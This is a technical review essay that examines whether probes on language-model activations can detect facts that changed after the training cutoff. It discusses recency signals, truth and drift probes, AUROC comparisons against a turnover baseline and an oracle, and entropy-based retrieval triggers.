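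If the training text supports both Z and A, it would be useful for the model to track which one it learned about more recently. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that models do something like this. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, each about a different group of famous people. They replaced every real name with an invented one, such as a random string of letters, so that the model couldn't draw on its original training.

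After all six stages, they prompted the model with a new type of question about each invented name and averaged the activations for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a straight line in training order. A linear probe could tell people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with about 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. In a version with two stages, they also trained the model to report the stage for a given name, and it was right for 79.8% of new names.

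A recency probe and a truth probe would still often disagree. In this experiment, the facts in the first dataset were as accurate as those in the sixth, so a truth probe should score them the same, while a recency probe should separate them. In ordinary training, the order in which a model processes text also need not match the order of events. Developers usually mix pages from different years, so a model may process a 2012 page about Z after a 2023 page about A.

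The signal doesn't purely measure time, either. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on one dataset for 15 passes instead of 5, that dataset's average moved further towards the recent end. Repeating an early dataset after the sixth stage moved its average all the way to that end. So an old claim could look recent if it appears often in the training text. After thirty more passes over all the data mixed together, every dataset should have been equally recent, but a probe could still tell the first from the sixth with about 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

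Perhaps the most relevant result for a changed fact comes from a variant in which every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each. A probe then had to detect when the model had learned a specific item about someone, rather than when it had first seen the name. Its accuracy was only about 60%, and fell to chance after mixed training. This variant is closer to what a probe would face than the version with separate groups of people, because Z, A and the office would all appear throughout the training text.

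Recency could become more informative if a developer continued training on text from 2025, since most of the new pages about the office would name B. But a 2025 obituary of Z would be just as recent. The experiments also used models of at most 8 billion parameters and artificial finetuning data, so it's unclear how strong the signal is for facts that a large model learned in its main training run.

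### Claims that became true only after the cutoff

The training text names A as the office holder, so it contradicts "B holds the office". But it neither supports nor contradicts "B holds the office in 2026" or claims about a company founded in 2025, as the first section explained. For an open-weight model, the release date at least limits which claims can be in doubt, because it is a strict upper bound on the knowledge cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out.

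*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how probes treat such claims. The study used 16 open models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and others were invented or fictional, like those about Norminsk and Bikini Bottom in the first section.

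They first measured how far apart the groups of activations were. For the city statements, the average distance from the true group was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fiction. So the models represented claims about unknown cities in much the same region as ordinary true and false claims, while fiction was clearly separate. (The fictional names also had somewhat different letter patterns, which may account for part of the gap.)

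They then tested how much a probe's verdicts depend on how these claims are labelled. The original probe separated true statements from everything else. They relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its verdicts changed. In the city data, 4.8% of verdicts flipped, compared with 12.2% for medicines and 40.6% for word meanings. When they relabelled the fiction instead, no more than 8.2% flipped in any of the three datasets.

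Many truth probes are trained only on true and false statements, so their training doesn't specify how to classify unsupported claims. The results for word meanings suggest that the boundary near such claims can depend heavily on the training labels, although relabelling invented statements as true is an extreme intervention. Two probes with the same accuracy on established facts could easily give different classifications for a statement about a company founded after the cutoff.

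These results apply less clearly to "B holds the office in 2026", because B and the office may both appear in the model's training text. Dies and colleagues left claims whose truth changes over time to future work.

The year 2026 adds a complication because it was still in the future at the cutoff. Models represent the difference between past and future years in some form. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations at the year's last token, in layers 4 to 22, that affects the choice of tense. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the model usually switched to the tense for that year. But the direction concerns only the year, not whether anything happened in it. In the early layers, even four-digit numbers that weren't years worked as replacements. The finding therefore doesn't show that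 the model can tell real events after the cutoff from invented ones, or that a truth probe gives claims about 2026 a special score.

### What to expect from a probe on undated claims

The best-supported prediction is for offices that one person, A, held for many years before the cutoff. In these cases, the most common claim in the training text, the truth at the cutoff and the model's usual answer are all the same, so a truth probe should score "A holds the office" as true and "B holds the office" as false long after B has taken over.

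If A replaced Z only a few months before the cutoff, "Z holds the office" might score at least as high as "A holds the office", although it was already false when training ended. This is less likely for a prominent office, given the low rates that Hossain and colleagues found, and more plausible for facts that few people write about. Putting the year in the claim should favour A over Z more strongly than putting today's date in the system prompt. For a claim about something that didn't exist at the cutoff, I would not expect different probes to agree.

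These predictions rest mostly on models' answers or the probabilities they gave to possible answers, which are only indirect evidence about a truth direction. None of the studies of dated knowledge in this section fitted a truth probe to changing facts. A model's answer depends on how the candidates compare, whereas a probe scores each claim separately. If a model gives Z a probability of 55% and A 45%, and always picks the more probable answer, it will name Z every time and give no sign that it has also stored A. A probe could still score both claims at 0.9, because the training text contains plenty of support for each.

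Similarly, finetuning Llama 2 towards 2022 changed its answers, but the activations for a bare statement about Z may not have moved towards "false". The finetuning might have changed only how the model chooses an answer. A direct test would use offices that changed hands a few years before the cutoff, and a model whose answers to the same questions are known. It would score the claims for the old and new holders separately, with and without a year. If the claim for the old holder scored high only where the model also named the old holder, answers would be a reasonable substitute for probing. If both claims scored high, the truth direction would be closer to "the training text has supported this at some point" than to truth at any particular date.

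## Do a model's activations show that a fact has probably changed?

The two-worlds argument rules out a probe that detects which facts changed after the cutoff, but not one that estimates how likely each fact is to have changed. Researchers have tried to build the second kind, called a drift probe. Its training labels record whether a fact has changed since the cutoff, not whether an answer is correct.

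### Telling changeable facts from fixed ones

An early step was to separate facts that can change from facts that can't. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) uses 35 relations from Wikidata, a structured database of facts, with up to 1,500 subjects for each. Thirteen of the relations can change, such as a team's head coach or a person's employer. Twelve are fixed and have one answer, such as a person's place of birth. The other ten are fixed but have several answers, such as the countries that border Chile. These ten serve as a control, because a model trained on shuffled text from many years might represent a club's successive coaches much like a country's neighbours.

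The researchers fitted linear probes to the last-layer activations of six models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on relations absent from the probes' training data. For instance, a probe trained on birthplaces and head coaches was tested on capitals and record labels. Accuracy was between about 0.74 and 0.89. A classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates reached 0.60 to 0.64, so the probes were detecting more than wording.

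The probes could also have used fame as a shortcut, because the subjects of the fixed facts tended to have Wikipedia pages in more languages. But the probes still did well among subjects of similar fame. In one such group they reached 85% to 95%, compared with 46% for a rule based on fame alone.

Fierro and colleagues also assigned the labels "changeable" and "fixed" to the relations at random and measured how hard the random labels were for a probe to learn. Without a probe, 6,230 training labels take 6,230 bits to transmit. With a probe on Llama-2 that learned from the labels as they were sent, the real labels took 537 bits and the random ones 4,722. Changeable relations therefore share something in the model's activations that an arbitrary set of relations doesn't.

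These labels apply to relations, though, not to individual facts. Every fact about who is head coach is labeled changeable, even if the coach has held the job since before the cutoff, so even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't show which coaches have left.

Activations may not be necessary for this task either. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, 2025) trained a small text classifier on questions from users of a chat assistant that linguists had sorted by whether their answers change. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.906 over seven languages, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. A classifier based on the Wikidata relations from MuLan scored 0.340 on the same questions, so a distinction between relations seems to transfer badly to the questions people ask.

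Language models can also estimate how fast an answer changes. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes models based on BERT, an early language model from Google, that were given a fact followed by the word "lasting" and filled in a duration, from seconds to centuries. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tested six models on sorting 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. The best model chose the exact class for 52% of the questions. When a neighboring class also counted as correct, the best score was 81%. The reference labels came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, but they matched the majority view of human annotators on 76% of a sample.

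The models were much worse at adjusting these estimates to circumstances. For some questions, the rate of change varies. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, changes often during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B two contexts for each such question, and the correct class differed between them. The model was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but it was right in both for only 15% of questions. If the two answers had been independent, it would have been right in both for 21%. So the model often kept the same estimate when the context should have changed it.

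### Labelling facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to predict change in individual facts. Their dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts in four relations: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. Each question asks about a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" For each fact, the researchers collected every holder, with exact start and end dates, from Wikidata as it stood on April 27, 2026. They left out years in which the holder changed partway through.

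A question counts as drifted for a model if the correct officeholder for that year took office after the model's cutoff, so the label can differ between models. For example, Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, so the question about 2024 has drifted for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff is September 2022, but not for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose cutoff is December 2023.

The model's answer plays no part in this label. The researchers sorted the answers separately, by matching each one against the list of holders. These are their main categories, with answers from Llama-2:

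| Category | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | No |
| Anachronism (names an earlier holder) | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | No |
| Stale recall (names someone who had left before the cutoff) | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Yes |
| Obsolete-current (names the holder at the cutoff) | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Yes |
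| Confabulation (names nobody on the list) | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Yes |

Confabulation was by far the most common of the three drifted categories. With the counts for all six models added together, about 72% of the answers in those categories named someone who had never held the position, 15% were stale recall and 13% named the holder at the cutoff. Most of these answers give no sign that the model had stored the old fact, although Elbadry and colleagues describe drift as a change in a "stored fact". A probe that predicts the label is therefore not necessarily detecting outdated knowledge.

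### How well the drift probe works

The researchers recorded activations at the first meaningful token of the model's answer and fitted a regularized logistic probe to them. They set aside 20% of the facts for testing and kept all questions about a fact in the same set.

They also trained and tested each probe only on years after the model's cutoff. A question about 2015 can't have drifted for a model with a 2022 cutoff, so on a mix of all years a probe could do well by separating early years from late ones. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the first version of the paper, this restriction lowered the mean AUROC from 0.96 to 0.89. That version reported each model's best layer, which favours layers that scored well by chance. When the researchers later chose the layer by cross-validation on the training facts, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models, with a mean of 0.870. When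 they left whole relations out of training, it was 0.821.

The year could still help the probe, since a fact is more likely to have changed as more time passes after the cutoff. To test this, the researchers removed the temporal markers from the prompts of held-out facts and scored them again with the same probe. Mean AUROC across five models fell from 0.919 to 0.881, so most of the signal doesn't come from these markers. Rewording the questions or corrupting some of their characters made little difference.

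The probe does more than detect when the model names a former holder. In both stale recall and anachronism, the model names someone who had left before the cutoff, but the fact has drifted only in stale recall. On every model, the average score before the sigmoid was positive for stale recall and negative for anachronism, with gaps of 4.2 to 9.8.

The comparison doesn't show that the probe detects a change, though. Facts that stayed the same after the cutoff are, on average, of kinds that change less often, so a probe that had learned only how often each kind of fact changes would also tend to give them lower scores.

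### Comparing the probe with past turnover

Elbadry and colleagues addressed this explanation with a baseline that uses no activations. For each fact, they counted the changes of holder before the cutoff and divided by the number of years on record, which gives a rate ρ. For a question about year t and a model with cutoff τ, the score is

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − τ)]

The score is the probability of at least one change if changes happen at random at a constant rate. A club that changed its coach six times in 12 years has a rate of 0.5 per year, so three years after the cutoff its score is 1 − e^(−1.5) = 0.78. A company that changed owner once in the same 12 years has a rate of 0.083 per year and a score of 1 − e^(−0.25) = 0.22.

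The formula can't rank facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, because their rate is zero and so is their score in every later year. The researchers therefore compared the two methods on the other 92% of questions, using the same held-out questions for both:

| Questions | AUROC, past turnover | AUROC, drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coaches | 0.810 | 0.920 |
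| Chairs | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owners | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All relations together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

The probe outperforms a simple count of past changes by 0.196 on all relations together. Part of this lead comes from ranking facts across relations, for instance coaches against owners, but the average lead within a single relation is still 0.139. The activations therefore contain information about drift that the count misses.

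But the formula is crude, so a model can make better predictions without any information about whether a fact changed. Pennsylvania's governors can serve only two terms in a row. When Llama-2's training text ended in September 2022, Tom Wolf was near the end of his second term and the election for his successor was two months away. A model could represent his departure by 2024 as almost certain from those facts alone. If the office had changed hands every six years on average, the formula would put the chance at only about 20%.

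A forecast can reach an AUROC of 0.905 if the chances of drift differ enough between facts. If half of the questions had a 5% chance of having drifted and the other half an 85% chance, a forecaster that could tell only which half a question belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.90. Elections, term limits and the date when each holder took office could plausibly produce a spread like that, especially when combined with the number of years since the cutoff.

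The probe's lead over the formula is slightly larger for owners, at 0.156, than for heads of government. If electoral timetables were the main extra clue, one might expect the lead to be largest for heads of government. Companies sometimes announce a sale or look for a buyer long before ownership changes, so the training text may contain advance warnings of those changes too, but nobody has tested which clues the probe uses.

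The probe is weaker where the training text probably contained less evidence. Its AUROC was 0.777 on facts with no earlier change and 0.905 on the rest. The researchers also counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, an open corpus of web text and other documents. AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. Dolma isn't the training data of any of the six models, so these counts are only a proxy. Still, a forecast would produce this pattern, since text with dates shows how often a position changes hands and how long the latest holder has been there.

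### The same question in two models

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe's drift score depends on what each model knows and not just on properties of the question. Their main evidence is a test on facts that changed between the cutoffs of two models. Both models received the same question, and each had its own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff should get the higher drift score because the fact changed after its cutoff but before the other model's. Across 12 pairs of models, the probability that the earlier model's score was higher was between 0.975 and 0.998. In the pairs for which the paper reports this figure, the later model's probe indicated drift when the earlier model's did not on at most 0.2% of questions.

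These numbers are much higher than the AUROCs on held-out facts, possibly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They compared Llama-2 with Qwen2.5-7B on 985 questions, but 20% of the whole dataset is only about 702. The counts for two other pairs, 618 for Llama-2 and Mistral-7B and 368 for Mistral and Qwen, add up to 986, almost the same number. We would expect these counts if the researchers used every question whose label differs between the two models being compared, including questions in the probes' training sets.

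If so, the result partly measures how well the probes fitted their own training labels. Llama-2's probe had the label "drifted" in training for many of these questions. Qwen's probe could have had the label "not drifted" for the same question if it concerned a year later than Qwen's cutoff. A probe with thousands of weights and fewer than 2,000 training questions can fit such labels closely, as it could with the relabelled offices in the second section. The researchers scored only held-out facts in several other analyses, but they don't mention doing so in this one.

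Time since the cutoff is another explanation. For a question about 2025, roughly 2.3 years have passed since Llama-2's cutoff and half a year since Qwen's. If a club changes its coach every two years on average, the turnover formula gives 0.68 for Llama-2 and 0.22 for Qwen, whether or not the coach left between the two cutoffs.

The activations could reflect this difference without any knowledge of the fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models' use of tense implies a present close to their own cutoff, so a question about 2023 could produce a "future year" signal in Llama-2 and a "past year" signal in Qwen. They didn't test whether drift probes use this signal. The drift probes were trained only on years after the cutoff, so the signal may have been of little use in training.

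Time since the cutoff does not explain one result well. The cutoffs of Mistral and Llama-3.1 are only three months apart, so the formula would give them similar scores. Yet the probability for that pair was 0.992, at least as high as for Llama-2 and Qwen, whose cutoffs are 21 months apart. This could be because Llama-3.1 had learned about the changes of late 2023. But models often learn little about the last few months before their cutoff, and Llama-3.1 answered most of the questions in the whole dataset incorrectly. Fitting to the training labels is a simpler explanation, because it would separate the two models equally well whatever the gap between their cutoffs.

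The paper does not report a control comparison on facts that stayed the same, such as a coach who held the job before both models' cutoffs and kept it through the year in question. If the model with the earlier cutoff still scored higher on these facts, that would suggest the scores reflect time since the cutoff. If both models scored low on them, and the gap on changed facts remained when neither probe had been trained on those changed facts, there would be much stronger evidence that the scores reflect fact-specific information. Without this control, the test shows that the scores depend on the model and its probe as well as on the question, but it can't show that they depend on information the model has about the change.

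Even a successful control would mostly be evidence about Qwen, the later model. Qwen's training text could include the appointment of a new coach in 2023, and its activations could reflect that the coach was still new at the cutoff, and so was less likely to have left by 2025. Llama-2's training text ended before the appointment, so a high score from its probe on a new fact would still have to come from a forecast.

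### Knowledge of a change, or a forecast of one?

Another experiment might suggest that models have some knowledge of the successor. For questions about heads of government, Elbadry and colleagues subtracted the average activations behind correct answers on unchanged facts from those behind stale recall. They then added the resulting direction to the activations on stale-recall questions. In all five models tested, the outdated name became less favoured, and the current officeholder's score before conversion to probabilities rose by between 0.03 and 4.04.

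But a current holder may have been a deputy, a rival candidate or a former holder before the cutoff, so the model could already have linked the name to the office. The same direction also raised the scores of past holders in three of the five models when the original answer was correct. The researchers conclude that the direction shifts probability between competing holders and does not encode whether a fact is out of date. The direction is also almost perpendicular to the drift probe's, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the probe detects.

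Information from after the cutoff could contribute in two ways. The first is through news that reached the model despite its declared cutoff, but this probably isn't the main source of the signal. On an extended set of 18 relations, discarding every training fact whose label would change if the cutoff were up to 12 months earlier or later lowered AUROC only from 0.882 to 0.840. The probe therefore doesn't depend on training examples from around the cutoff, although some of the test facts could still involve leaked news.

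The second is the probe's labels, which come from 2026. Many US governors left office in January 2023, shortly after Llama-2's cutoff. If some of them are in the probe's training set, the probe could learn that questions about governors in 2023 or later have often drifted, and apply this to states outside that set, even when the data is split by fact. The probe would then contain information that the model lacks, though only about governors in general and not Pennsylvania's in particular.

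The signal is therefore best understood as a forecast, perhaps helped by shared events like these. A high drift score is a good reason to look up who governs Pennsylvania, but it isn't evidence that the model encodes Wolf's departure.

Unexpected events would provide a sharper test than any in the paper. Researchers could compare officeholders who left on schedule with those who died suddenly in office and those who were due to leave but stayed. If the probe is forecasting, it should miss most of the sudden deaths and wrongly flag many of the officeholders who stayed. If it correctly separated the sudden deaths from those who stayed on new facts, the likely explanation would be leaked news or shared events in the labels, since nothing else in the training text could distinguish the two groups.

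## Does a truth or correctness probe notice an outdated answer?

A drift probe needs training labels that record which facts have changed. Truth probes don't, and neither do correctness probes, which predict whether a model's own answer is right. If either kind gave outdated answers low scores, a monitor could catch them without anyone tracking changes in the world.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that truth and correctness probes can't detect outdated answers. The first version of their paper called such methods "blind to drift by construction". As evidence, they report that the drift direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, and that existing truth and uncertainty methods detect drift barely better than chance. These results support a narrower conclusion than theirs, mainly because a perfect detector of wrong answers would probably have done badly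 on the same test.

### The angle between the directions

The researchers trained three probes on the same kind of activations. One predicted drift, one predicted whether the model's answer was correct, and one predicted whether the model was more uncertain than its correctness would suggest. They compared the weight vectors by their cosine:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

A cosine of 1 means two probes point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. In the current version of the paper, the cosines between the drift probe and the other two probes all lie between -0.090 and 0.090, so the angles are all within about five degrees of perpendicular.

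A small cosine is weak evidence on its own, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, random pairs typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Probes for closely related properties can also be nearly perpendicular. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. The cosines between these directions were all below 0.15 in two small models. The science direction still beat a weak baseline by 6 to 20 percentage points at choosing answers in related exam subjects.

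Perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8 if the two numbers in the activations are uncorrelated and the first has three times the standard deviation of the second. Elbadry and colleagues therefore also checked whether the scores were correlated. In the first version, the correlation between drift and correctness scores was between −0.02 and −0.12, and no correlation between drift and uncertainty scores exceeded 0.20 in size.

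They also tested whether the drift probe depends on the other two directions, by deleting those directions from the activations. To delete a single direction w from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

For example, with h = (2, 3) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 5 and |w|² is 2, so h′ = (2, 3) − 2.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). After the deletion, the score along w is zero for this activation and every other one. The researchers deleted the correctness and uncertainty directions together and trained a new drift probe on what remained. Its AUROC differed from the original probe's by at most 0.001. They then deleted ten directions one after another, training a new correctness or uncertainty probe each time to find the next one. The drift AUROC changed by at most 0.012 for correctness and 0.007 for uncertainty.

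But these tests can miss a real relationship. Activations are redundant, so a retrained probe can often recover deleted information from the directions that remain. Correctness and uncertainty are known to be related, and their scores had correlations of −0.13 to −0.40 in the same data, yet deleting the other directions lowered the AUROC of their probes by no more than 0.008. So drift could still be related to correctness, even though the deletions show that the drift probe doesn't need those particular directions.

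### Why differences of means overlap more

The result also depends on how the researchers found the directions. When Elbadry and colleagues used differences of means instead of trained probes, the cosine between drift and correctness ranged from −0.15 to −0.45, and the cosine between drift and uncertainty ranged from 0.09 to 0.60. Correctness and uncertainty overlapped most, with cosines from −0.37 to −0.92.

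They attribute this to features that affect several properties at once. If the model knows little about a football club, its answer is more likely to be wrong and more likely to be uncertain, so a feature that marks unfamiliar names shifts the averages for both wrong and uncertain answers. A trained probe gives such a feature little weight because the feature also varies a lot among right answers and among wrong ones.

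Suppose each activation consisted of three numbers that vary independently within each class. The first measures how unfamiliar the name is and has a within-class variance of 30, while the other two have a variance of 1. The difference between class means is (3, 1, 0) for drift and (−3, 0, 1) for correctness, so the cosine between these two vectors is −0.9. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple trained probe, divides each component by the variance of the corresponding number. This gives weights of (0.1, 1, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 1), whose cosine is about −0.01.

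Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar gap in unrelated data. In Qwen3-1.7B, the difference of means and the trained probe both separated refusals from confident wrong answers, but their directions were 63 degrees apart. As in the example, the wrong answers were spread out along roughly the same axis as the line between the averages of the two groups.

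This matters for truth directions because Marks and Tegmark preferred to compute them as a difference of means. A monitor that uses such a direction might give somewhat lower scores to answers about changed facts, perhaps because these facts tend to involve less familiar names. That would be a side effect of unfamiliarity, not evidence that the monitor had detected a change.

### What would a perfect detector of wrong answers score?

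Elbadry and colleagues next tested whether existing methods could detect drift. Three of them read activations:

- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction, without using truth labels, along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1.
- SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones.
- Semantic entropy probes predict how much the meaning of the model's answers would vary if someone asked it the same question repeatedly.

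On questions about years after the cutoff, these methods had mean AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56 for detecting drift, compared with 0.870 for the drift probe. A network like SAPLMA's reached about 0.8 in the first version when trained on drift labels, so the network design doesn't explain the low scores.

The results don't establish that truth probes accept outdated answers. The test scores a method on how well it ranks questions about changed facts above questions about unchanged ones, but these small models answered most of the unchanged ones wrongly too, often with the name of someone who had never coached the club or chaired the organisation. A truth probe that correctly marked all those answers as wrong would therefore score lower.

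Imagine an oracle that always knows whether an answer is correct, and use "wrong" as its signal for drift. If every answer about a changed fact is wrong, the oracle ranks a changed fact above an unchanged one whenever the model got the unchanged one right. Otherwise the two tie, and a tie counts as half. If c is the share of correct answers on unchanged facts,

AUROC = c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.5 + c/2

For Llama-2, the paper's category counts include 2,020 answers on unchanged facts, of which 279 are correct. So c is 0.138 and the oracle's AUROC is 0.57. The same calculation for all six models gives:

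| Model | Answers on unchanged facts | Correct | Share correct | AUROC of a perfect oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,020 | 279 | 13.8% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 2,628 | 422 | 16.1% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,932 | 538 | 18.3% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,195 | 261 | 8.2% | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,215 | 763 | 23.7% | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3,001 | 352 | 11.7% | 0.56 |

The average is 0.58, only slightly above what CCS, SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes achieved, so their low scores don't show how well they detect wrong answers. The weak correlation between scores is also less surprising given that, on Llama-2's counts, even perfect drift and correctness labels have a correlation of only −0.24.

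The calculation relies on two assumptions. It treats every answer about a changed fact as wrong, which should be nearly true. It also uses counts from all years between 2010 and 2026, whereas the researchers tested the methods only on years after each model's cutoff. The paper doesn't give the number of correct answers for those later years. Models could do better on them, because the right answer for an unchanged fact is whoever held the position at the cutoff. For Llama-2, the counts still give a limit. At least 1,219 of its 1,994 questions about later years concerned changed facts. If all 279 of its correct answers fell in those years, the oracle would score between 0.68 and 0.78, depending on how the answers that the researchers excluded are treated. For Gemma-2-9B, the counts are too loose to give a useful limit.

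These counts conflict with a simulation in the paper, in which sending a random 20% of questions to a database that always returned the right answer gave 71.7% accuracy. This implies that the models answered about 65% of the other questions correctly. Under the category counts, the average would be at most about 32%, even if every correct answer came from the later years, so the simulation probably selected questions or counted correct answers differently. If the models did answer 65% correctly, the oracle's AUROC would be at least 0.82, and scores of 0.53 to 0.56 would be strong evidence against the truth methods.

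Real probes can score higher than the oracle because they give graded scores and can rank some wrong answers above others. In the first version, a correctness probe on Mistral-7B detected drift with an AUROC of 0.71. The drift probe scored 0.99 in the same comparison, well above its held-out results, so the comparison data probably included training questions or earlier years.

The paper's results support several of its claims. Apart from the drift probe, the methods it tests are poor detectors of drift in practice, and anyone who wants to know which facts have probably changed should train on labels for change. The drift probe also does more than detect wrong answers, at least for Llama-2, where its AUROC of 0.914 is above even the highest estimate for the oracle. But the results don't show that the angle between the directions causes the other methods to fail, or that a truth probe can't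 tell an outdated answer from a correct one.

A simulation on four models tested that question more closely by excluding invented names, so that every answer named a real present or past holder. Each method could choose a fifth of the questions to look up. The drift probe caught 66% of the outdated answers, semantic entropy probes caught 34% and SAPLMA caught 30%. A perfect detector of wrong answers could only choose at random among them. About half of these answers were wrong across all years. If the proportion is similar after the cutoff, the perfect detector would have caught roughly 40%, not far above SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probes.

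### Why confident stale answers escape entropy checks

Many systems use the model's uncertainty to decide when to look something up. A common measure is entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next token and high when it spreads that probability over many. If the model learned that Wolf governs Pennsylvania, it can retrieve his name as easily after he has left office as before. When the model invents a name, it doesn't have the same support from training, so entropy is usually higher.

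The measurements fit this explanation. In the first version of the paper, mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers on unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. An entropy check with a threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of stale recalls on average, from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen2.5. About 31% of stale recalls had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

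When the researchers allowed look-ups for a fifth of the questions, entropy still caught 45% of stale facts, compared with 20% for a random choice, 29% for a correctness probe and 63% for the drift probe. Semantic entropy caught only 24%, because a model that has stored an old name tends to repeat it each time someone asks.

### How the model arrives at a stale name

Elbadry and colleagues also investigated how the model uses the year in the question. They paired prompts that differed only in the year and had different correct answers, then copied activations from the first prompt's run into the second's, one layer and token position at a time. The first prompt's correct answer lost its advantage in the second run, and they measured recovery, the share of that loss that a copy restored. If the answer led by 4 in the first run and trailed by 2 in the second, and the copy gave it a lead of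 1, recovery was (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

In Llama-2, copying activations at the year's position restored the answer fully in layers up to 15 and hardly at all from layer 19 onward. Between layers 16 and 19, recovery from copying at the end of the entity's name rose from 0.13 to 1.29. By layer 19, the information about the year had moved to the name and been used to select an answer. Mistral showed a similar pattern. In the other four models, the information moved to the last position of the prompt instead.

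The researchers suggest that the drift probe reads the result of this selection. That is plausible for Llama-2, where the probe worked best at layer 28, but in Mistral it worked best at layer 6, before the layers where selection happens. The probe reads a position in the answer, so even at layer 6 it may already have had access to the answer's first token. But a forecast based on the kind of fact and the year wouldn't require the selection.

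They then split the final score of the model's answer into the contributions of the layers' MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The average layer-by-layer curves for stale recall and confabulation were similar, with correlations between 0.815 and 0.997. They think this explains why output confidence can't separate the two. However, their own entropy figures differ clearly between the two groups, and a probe trained to separate them had an AUROC of at least 0.889 in every model. The similarity mostly shows that both kinds of name emerge at similar depths.

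The steering direction from the previous section is nearly orthogonal to the drift probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.045 to 0.103. Adding the steering direction shifted probability away from the outdated name, but removing it changed none of 300 outputs in Llama-2 and at most 9% in the three other models tested. The models can evidently produce their usual answers without it. Nobody has tested whether they use whatever the drift probe detects, so the results don't show that the models represent a change but don't use it when answering.

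### Do activations hold right answers that the output lacks?

A truth probe could help with outdated answers if models often represented the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found considerable evidence of such hidden knowledge. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they measured how often different scoring methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A linear probe outperformed the best method based on the model's output probabilities by a relative 40% on average, but by only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

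More recent results mostly suggest the opposite. In the first version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations of right and wrong answers over 50 questions and used the resulting direction to choose among multiple-choice answers. With Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy on science questions from 44.4% to 66.5%. The baseline was the probability of the answer's text, which also depends on how common its wording is. In the revised version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, the direction scored below the best output-based method in all 36 comparisons on knowledge benchmarks.

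The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Correct answers in TruthfulQA are often denials or qualified statements, and the direction may reflect that style. The result therefore may not carry over to outdated facts, even though they, like misconceptions, are false claims with a lot of support in text.

Two other studies measured how much better correctness can be predicted with activations than without them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with predictors based on the model's output. For two models, this raised AUROC by 0.002 and 0.004 on a task where the baseline was already near the maximum, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. Kazei compared probes with predictors that use only the question. Activations improved the accuracy of predicting whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points or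 less for Qwen3-1.7B, and by 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of trivia questions.

The disagreement probably has several causes. *Inside-Out* trained its probe on about 2,000 questions about the same four relations as the test questions, while the correctness direction was based on 50 examples. The models and baselines also differ. Activations sometimes contain useful extra information about correctness, but that isn't a safe assumption for a new model or a new kind of question.

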